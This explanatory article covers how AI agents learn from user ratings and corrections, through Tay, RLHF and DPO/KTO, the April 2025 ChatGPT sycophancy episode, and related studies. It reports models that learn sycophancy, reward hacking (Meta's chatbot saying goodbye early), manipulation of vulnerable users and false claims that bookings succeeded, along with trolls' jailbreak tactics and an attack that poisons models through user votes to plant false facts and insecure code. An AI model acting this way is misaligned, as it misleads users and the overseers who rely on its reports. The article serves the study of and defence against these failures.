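# How AI agents learn from users' prompts and feedback, and how far those signals can be trusted

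## How agents learn from the people who use them

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for people by taking actions, such as editing files or calling software tools. Nearly all now run on large language models, and many change with use. Developers collect what users type, rate, accept, reject and correct, and use it to change how the agent later behaves, either for that user or for everyone. An older way of teaching a model what people want, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on judgements that developers buy from selected people under controlled conditions. Signals from ordinary users cost far less and come from real work, but these users are not selected and may be careless, mistaken or hostile.

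Microsoft encountered hostile users in March 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a teenager, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Two days after the launch, CNN (2016) reported Microsoft's explanation that a "coordinated attack" had exploited a "critical oversight" in its preparations for abuse. Some users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me", and others coaxed it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft withdrew Tay after sixteen hours, according to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024), a study of the chatbot that replaced it. In an email that Snopes (2016) printed, Microsoft attributed the trouble to learning ("As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate"), but outsiders who went through the tweets found little sign that Tay had learned from users. The blog Exploring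 Possibility Space (2016) at first claimed that phrases planted through the repeat command had entered Tay's stock of language, then retracted the claim for lack of evidence. *TayAndYou*, an essay on the site Smerity.com, traced one much-noticed reply to a tweet from a month earlier and called it quite possible that Tay learned nothing at all after its launch. Neither writer had seen Tay's code, and how much Tay learned, as opposed to repeated on command, remains unknown outside Microsoft.

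### Weights and text

Learning changes how an agent behaves in later conversations, while repeating a sentence on command does not. Users can easily confuse the two. Brinkman and Grudin describe people who argued with Zo, Tay's successor, and were pleased to think they had changed its opinion, although Zo had only contradicted itself and kept nothing from a conversation beyond a few keywords.

For agents, the most important kind of learning is procedural, which means learning how to do a task rather than storing a fact about the world or the user. For example, an agent might store the fact that a customer's office is in Leeds, but it learns a procedure when it learns to scan her receipt before filling in her company's expense form, which rejects claims without a scan. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, take the idea from psychology, where procedural memory covers skills like typing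 or riding a bike. They observe that an agent's know-how is usually either in instructions written by hand or in the model's parameters, where it is expensive to update.

A procedure can be stored in a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The weights hold the model's policy, the rule by which it assigns a probability to each possible response or action. A procedure can also be stored in text that the model reads before it acts. This text includes memory saved from earlier sessions, instructions written by a user or a company, and skills, which are saved procedures that the agent loads when it needs them. In *ProcMEM* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a skill specifies the situation that calls for it, the steps to follow and the condition for stopping. Such text changes the model's behavior while the weights stay fixed.

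Suppose a programmer tells her coding agent to run the tests before it saves any change to the shared project. If the agent writes this into a memory file, the instruction applies to her, or to her team if they share the file, and takes effect immediately or at the next session. If the model's developer instead trains the instruction into the weights, it affects everyone who uses the model, including people whose projects have no tests. The developer must first gather enough examples, then train, check and release a new version, which takes at least hours and often much longer.

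A rule stored as text is also easier to inspect and undo than one stored in the weights. The programmer can open the memory file and read the line about tests that the agent will load, though the model may still overlook it or read it oddly. No single number among the model's billions of weights holds the rule, so the developer has to infer what the model learned by watching what it does. The programmer can undo the change by deleting the line, but the developer must either restore an earlier version of the weights, losing whatever else the model has learned since, or train again in the opposite direction and hope that nothing else changes. Mi and colleagues add that weight updates are costly, can narrow a model's general abilities and risk "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training wipes out old skills.

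Text also has drawbacks. A model can read only a limited amount of it at a time, and Mi and colleagues point out that an agent that stores whole past episodes has to use that space to work out again what each episode implies. Several research systems therefore have the agent condense its experience into short procedures, which it adds, revises and deletes as it works. The ease of editing text also makes it easier for other people to add lines to the file that the user may not want.

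### Four kinds of signal

Users give agents four kinds of signal: ratings, observed behaviour, written corrections and standing instructions. These differ mainly in how much the user spells out and how much the system has to infer.

A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a number of stars, or a choice between two answers. It is easy to convert into a score that training can increase, but it doesn't include the user's reason. A thumbs-down on a long answer about tax might mean that the answer was false, slow, or correct but unwelcome.

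Observed behaviour takes no extra effort from users, so it is plentiful. A coding tool can record whether a programmer keeps the code it suggested, rewrites it, rephrases the request or gives up. But a developer has to decide what each action means, and the obvious interpretation can be badly wrong. Brinkman and Grudin went through the complete chat logs of 2,000 people who had talked to the chatbot Zo and sorted the people by motive. Those who came for its games and other built-in skills averaged 7.5 exchanges per session, while those who treated it as a girlfriend averaged 40.4. People who did little but curse at Zo also stayed longer than average. Brinkman and Grudin attribute this more to poor impulse control than to anything Zo did. A developer who took long conversations as a sign of quality and trained on them would have pushed the chatbot towards simulated romance and quarrels.

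A written correction, such as "no, the invoice date goes at the top", identifies the fault and often explains how to fix it. The agent still has to work out whether the correction applies to this invoice, all invoices or every document from now on. The user settles that herself when she gives a standing instruction, such as "always show prices without tax", which applies until she withdraws it. Standing instructions can still become outdated or conflict with one another.

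A single thumbs-up conveys so little that ratings are mostly useful in bulk. Developers therefore tend to use them, along with observed behaviour, to update the model's weights. One correction or instruction is useful on its own, so it is most naturally stored as text, though developers can also gather thousands of written corrections and train on them.

### RLHF, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the natural baseline for comparing the ways agents learn from users, because developers choose who gives the feedback, what they are asked and how their answers are used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. *Training language models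 to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI carried out these steps for its InstructGPT models, forerunners of ChatGPT.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test. It trained them, gave them detailed written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers, which produced the starting model. They then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs of the form "A is better than B".

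The reward model turns these verdicts into a number. It is a language model with its last layer removed and replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one score, r. It learns to predict people's choices through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns as high a probability as possible to the choices people made. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them.

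A one-point gap between the reward model's scores for A and B can arise in two different situations. Everyone may slightly prefer A and sometimes pick B by accident, or 73% of people may firmly prefer A while the other 27% prefer B just as firmly. The reward model gives the same scores in both cases, and a language model trained on those scores will lean towards A for everybody.

In the last step the language model answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the kind of answer that scored well. No person judges anything at this stage, which is where the danger lies. The reward model learned from responses of a certain sort. Far away from those its scores are guesswork, and a policy that chases high scores will find the places where the guesses are too generous. Raising the reward by a route its designers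 did not intend goes by the name of reward hacking. To hold it back, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximised

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the probability that the model in training gives that response, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. A response that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β points, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The developers choose β, which controls how far the model may stray from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used this kind of penalty on language models, and its labellers picked the best of four responses.

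The procedure worked well by the measure OpenAI chose, which was its contractors' preferences. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters to GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had contributed no training data, agreed. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and their own researchers, and they don't claim that it captures human values more broadly.

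Preference tuning avoids the laborious work of keeping a separate reward model and running a reinforcement-learning loop. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the two responses, each measured against the starting model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. In the σ formula, DPO uses how much likelier a response has become since training began as the reward, which builds the restraint on drifting into the method.

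Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also removes the need for paired responses. Each response needs only one label, good or bad, and training makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, again relative to the starting model. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose account of how people weigh gains and losses inspired the form of its formula. KTO is practical for learning from users because someone using a chatbot ordinarily sees one answer and presses one button, which provides the single label that KTO needs.

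### When users take the annotators' place

Much of the interest in learning from users is financial. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while users give feedback for free.

Users also differ from hired annotators in how they are selected. OpenAI screened its contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful output. Users select themselves, those who rate may differ greatly from those who don't, and a heavy user can send hundreds of ratings for every one from somebody else. OpenAI's customers supplied prompts for InstructGPT, but contractors did the judging, and the company still took no more than 200 prompts from any one account. Brinkman and Grudin classed 16% of the people who showed real interest in the chatbot Zo as trolls, whom a company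 hiring annotators would try to screen out. They chose their sample to balance platforms and levels of activity, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of trolls in the general public.

Annotators and users also judge responses by different standards. Annotators work from a written definition of "better", which the developer can rewrite. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A thumbs-up button comes with no such definition, so each user applies their own. Users do have the advantage of knowing what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had only the prompt to go by and might have misread what its author wanted.

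Whether the rater can check the answer depends on the task. Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can only rate how convincing the reply sounds. An annotator may know no more than the user, but has time to look things up and may skip a task that is too unclear. With agents, the user can be the better judge, because she finds out whether the program runs or the hotel has the booking, while an annotator reading a transcript does not. However, she may find out a week after she submitted her rating.

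Finally, users can have more to gain by lying than annotators do. An annotator has little stake in which answer wins, so if he rushes, his errors will be careless rather than slanted. A user may have a lot at stake. A seller may want the assistant to recommend his product, and a troll may want a screenshot of an embarrassing reply. Brinkman and Grudin watched trolls try to embarrass Microsoft through its chatbot Zo. The trolls raised one touchy subject after another, tried variations when something worked, reported back to their group and enlisted others. Some had worked out that Zo's filters also checked messages backwards for bad intent.

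### Noise, bias and manipulation

A signal can fail through noise, which is random error, through bias, which is error that leans one way, or through manipulation, which is error that someone causes on purpose. A simple vote shows why the difference matters. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, the raters judge it independently of one another, and the majority decides. If each rater is right with probability p, then a majority of 11 is right with probability

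Σ C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11−k), summed over k = 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) counts the ways to choose which k raters get it right. With p at 70%, this comes to about 92%. With 101 such raters it passes 99.99%. Each rater is wrong nearly a third of the time, but the errors are noise, and they cancel.

Pooling ratings reduces random error but reinforces any bias the raters share. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%, so both groups do worse than one rater picked at random.

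On most questions people do no worse than a coin at picking the better reply, but on some they do. Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan with a fatal flaw and chooses between a reply that points out the flaw and one that praises the plan. If most users in this position choose the praise, p is below one half for questions of that type, however well the same people judge recipes or code. Sincere ratings can therefore produce sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. ChatGPT's April 2025 update made sycophancy notorious. An average accuracy of 70% over all questions can hide a group of questions at 40%, and collecting more ratings makes the model worse on that group while improving it on questions where raters usually choose the better reply.

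Agreement among raters does not show whether they are usually right or usually wrong. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high. Two independent raters would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²) whether each was right 84% of the time or only 16% of the time. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs an outside check on the truth, such as a test the code must pass or an expert who looked up the answer.

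Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while judgements from AI models have little noise and a lot of bias, so human data is worth cleaning. This fairly describes data that developers commissioned, but low bias is a much less safe assumption when users rate answers that flatter them.

Manipulation affects a vote differently because liars can coordinate. If six accounts that always vote for the wrong answer join the earlier group of 11 raters who are right 70% of the time, the chance of a correct majority falls from 92% to about 31%. Among 101 honest raters, the same six accounts would make almost no difference. Having more honest raters therefore protects a vote against a fixed group of liars, as long as those raters vote on the question under attack and new accounts are not easy to create. Limiting how much any one account can contribute also helps against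 manipulation, but it doesn't reduce bias.

All of this applies when someone pools signals from many users. When an agent writes one user's correction straight into its memory, there is no other feedback to outweigh her mistakes. If she is right 70% of the time, three in ten of the procedures it learns from her will be wrong. But a mistake affects only whoever loads that memory, and she can delete it.

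## Ratings as a reward: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, mentions a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two reports on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

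OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that a new prompt could not remove the update itself, which was a new set of weights.

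### What OpenAI had added

OpenAI trains GPT-4o by reinforcement learning with many reward signals at once, whereas InstructGPT had a single reward model. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

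OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer report, it said that several changes in the update may each have played a part, including better use of memory, fresher training data and the ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

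Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation. They said the teams that investigated the update had found that training put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's reports includes the weights or the results of removing one change while keeping the others. The ratings are therefore the most likely cause, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery they caused.

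### How a modest weight can tip the balance

Some invented scores show how a reward that is useful in most cases can change a model's behaviour abruptly. Take again the user with the flawed business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight and the primary reward carries the rest, the totals are

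candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, which makes w about 29%.

| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Small changes in the totals can change the model's behaviour sharply. Under the kind of drift penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the candid one by e^(d/β), where d is the flattering answer's lead in total score and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.02, again an invented number, and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, then with 20% of the weight on ratings, d is −0.06 and the trained model flatters about 5% of the time. With 40%, d is +0.08 and it flatters about 98% of the time.

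The flattering answer can also overtake the candid one without anyone raising the weight on ratings, because it scores higher whenever that weight is more than 0.4 times the weight on the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward has 75% of the weight and ratings have 25%, so the candid answer scores higher. Engineers then add a third reward, on which both answers score the same, and take its 25% from the primary reward. Ratings still have 25%, but that is now half of the primary reward's 50%, so the flattering answer scores higher. An engineer who tested the third reward by itself would have found nothing wrong with it. OpenAI's account, that individually harmless changes did damage together, is therefore at least arithmetically plausible.

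### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests focused mostly on misuse by malicious users, and trials by its own staff. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who still had the old one. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

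The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts their ratings. According to four employees, the winning version, called HH inside the company, also made people more likely to return each day.

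Some of the staff who tried the model by hand told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH went too far in keeping conversations going and validating users in extravagant language, and that team members opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI's report describes a vaguer warning. It says that sycophancy was not an explicit item in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The company had to choose between quantitative results that supported the release and a few experts' impressions. It relied on the quantitative results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

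Users rejected the update within days, even though those in the A/B test had approved of it. The complaints may have come from different people, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's most vocal users. Users may also have found one warm reply pleasant but the twentieth in a row plainly insincere, which a rating of a single reply cannot show. OpenAI leaned towards this explanation in its first report, writing that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

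### Training on nothing but ratings

The April update changed many things at once, so it is a poor test of what ratings do by themselves. Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had run an experiment in which ratings were the only reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, whose ratings came from a second language model. The researchers trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations using KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

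They built four settings in which they expected trouble:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Other users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, and gave better ratings later if they did it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
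- In political conversations it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model had shown almost none of it outside the third setting.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users sensible and left only a small share who would respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else.

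The sensible users' ratings did not outweigh those of the vulnerable users because the model could give the two groups different replies. If a model gives everyone the same kind of reply, its average reward is 0.98 times the sensible users' rating plus 0.02 times the vulnerable users' rating, so the sensible users' ratings decide which kind of reply earns the most. But a model that can tell the groups apart can raise both terms by giving each group the reply it rates highest. This model could tell them apart from the users' background descriptions, which implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the model still singled out vulnerable users when nothing said they were gullible.

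Several safeguards worked less well than the researchers had hoped. They mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, up to three quarters of the data, but harmful behaviour fell only a little. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking service, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained.

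Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, so a developer who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the model was safe. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's, presumably because the test questions were unlike anything a vulnerable user would write. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left most of the harm in place. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable way to detect harm, since it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

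An obvious objection is that no real users took part. The researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward bad answers, and they concede that one setting, in which users try something harmful and enjoy it, is unrealistic. They reply that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and perhaps unethical, and that their conclusion requires only that a few users give ratings of this kind. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on real annotators' judgements taught models to mislead those annotators about factual and coding questions.

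The reply is sound but limited. The experiment shows that this sort of training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users, and similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, of up to 27 billion parameters, suggest that the effect is not specific to Llama. The experiment cannot show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use. Unlike OpenAI's training, it also had no separate reward for accuracy or helpfulness to counter the user feedback.

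### Hearts from real users

Meta had both real users and competing rewards when it trained a model on the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose these "love" reactions over other signals partly because users who sent them were more likely to return. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot are likely both to send hearts and to come back.

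Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers collected a million examples, deliberately raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. The model forecast overall reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rates that Meta had measured. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave the chatbot a lower score for rightly refusing a request, since users seldom put a heart on a refusal.

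Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For all three, the training reward gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, as judged by reward models trained on annotators' work. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
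|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The evidence for the larger gain is strong, but the smaller gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and even that range may be too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score and lower safety scores.

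The last column shows a clear case of reward hacking. People tend to send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is saying goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot began to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

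The gain in hearts looks small beside the side effect. For every million replies, the strongest version collected about 1,280 hearts, compared with 1,000 for the baseline, and produced some 21,000 more replies containing "bye". Most of those goodbyes received no heart, but training reinforced them because they slightly raised the predicted chance of one. Misplaced goodbyes are easy to spot in the chats, and Han and colleagues noticed them, but they found it much harder to describe what else had changed beyond a more cheerful tone and more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a reader would also have the most trouble telling warmth from flattery.

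### Do people rate flattery higher?

A heart shows that someone was pleased, but not whether agreement was the reason. Controlled experiments can vary the agreement while holding other things steadier. The largest set is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

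People rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. But the advice arguably served them worse. After the live chats, those who talked to the affirming chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Making the tone friendlier or more neutral did not change these effects on judgement. One limitation for training is that the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of criticism.

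In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

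Two further studies suggest that people like flattery only up to a point. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version got no special instructions. In a factual test where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain note that they did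 not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler manner, so the accuracy-first version may have scored lower because of its tone.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra flattery could slightly lower users' approval. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, some of them after talking to a chatbot that knew which way they were leaning. In the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning. In a version instructed to be more sycophantic, 77% did. People rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, by less than a tenth of a point.

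These results fit together if approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to agreeable, then levels off at about the agreeableness of ordinary models. The subject probably matters too, since people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment puzzle. The rise in approval is a worry for training because a developer who makes a model more candid should expect its ratings to fall, even if its answers improve. The studies are less useful for explaining why HH beat an already agreeable model in OpenAI's A/B test. HH differed from that model in many other ways, and ChatGPT users choose whether to press the thumbs-up button, whereas these researchers asked every participant for a rating.

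### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop training on ratings, but its first report said it would change how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gives no details of either. It also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

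Waiting longer before measuring satisfaction should catch some mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it, so a rating given a week later would have been more informative than one given when the draft appeared. But in about 50 other cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other false ideas that the AI had validated. Most still believed them when the conversation ended, and such users might report being satisfied for a long time.

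Return visits are a doubtful check for a similar reason. HH had increased them, and participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the chatbot that took their side. Return visits also matter commercially. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold. It was less validating than GPT-4o, which it replaced as the default in August 2025. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

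The version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the restored March version. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Other developers' models also tend to favour the user's view. Conlon and Schwardmann put their decision problems to 102 further models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026, and every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The average size of this bias had shown no significant trend since 2024.

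## How one user's votes can change a model for everyone

As far as anyone knows, the users whose ratings helped make ChatGPT overly flattering in April 2025 were voting sincerely. Someone could also vote to plant something in a model, such as a false claim or a careless coding habit. Researchers call this poisoning, which means supplying data to make a learning system behave as the supplier wants.

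*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested three apparent limits on an ordinary user's power to change a model, and found that they protect the model only partly. The user's votes are a tiny fraction of the total, and she can only react to the model's replies, not write them. Many researchers have also thought that preference tuning changes a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge.

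The attacker in the experiment has only a user account. He writes prompts and votes thumbs-up or thumbs-down on responses written entirely by the model. The developer periodically trains the model on all users' votes and serves the new version to everyone.

### How approval carries over

Users can easily get a chatbot to produce a false sentence, as Tay's users found. If a user gives that sentence a thumbs-up, the model can learn from it, because the sentence enters the next round of training as an example of a good reply.

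The attacker sets up a conversation in which the model may give either an ordinary reply or a false one, and approves only the false one. Training then makes the false reply more likely in that conversation. Because training adjusts weights that the model uses in every conversation, the false reply can also become more likely elsewhere when the same subject comes up. Developers depend on this effect when they train a model on a few thousand good answers to improve its answers to millions of other questions.

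More carries over if the contrived conversation resembles the question that other people will ask. The attack also works best when the model is about equally likely to give either reply, and a simplified calculation shows why. Let p be the probability of the false reply, and suppose that training adjusts only the log-odds between the two replies. Each approval then pushes the log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If p is 99%, there is almost nothing left to push. If p is 1%, each approval pushes hard, but the attacker sees the false reply only once in a hundred attempts. The average push per attempt is proportional to

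p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

Contrived conversations of this kind drew the false reply 68% of the time from Zephyr and 47% from Qwen, both small open models, and 43% from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5. The researchers trained only the small models, so they showed that an attacker can get GPT-5 to produce the desired replies to vote on, but not how those votes would change it.

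### What 200 examples did

The main experiment used the version of Zephyr with seven billion parameters and trained it by KTO, with one good-or-bad label per reply. The training set had 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 stood for the attacker's votes, and the other 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. Hillel and colleagues tried to plant three kinds of content:

- facts about an invented African animal called the wag
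- false financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index
- a setting in Python code that switches off a program's check that it has reached the genuine server, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data

To test for the wag, they asked the model to choose between a false statement and a true one. It chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the contrived conversations also included the ordinary question. For the financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. When the researchers asked the model to write programs instead of offering it a choice, it used the insecure setting in 60% of its answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed these effects.

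A model that guessed between two statements would pick the false one half the time, so at 51% the weaker version of the attack had removed the model's preference for the truth without giving it a preference for the falsehood. The 65% figure does reflect a preference for the falsehood, though a modest one. It is unlikely that training had merely damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, because the general test uses that format too.

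The researchers also measured what an attacker could do with direct access to the training data. They paired the ordinary question with the false answer and marked that answer as good. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of the multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of its open-ended answers. An attacker limited to prompts and votes is therefore considerably weaker.

### Facts and habits

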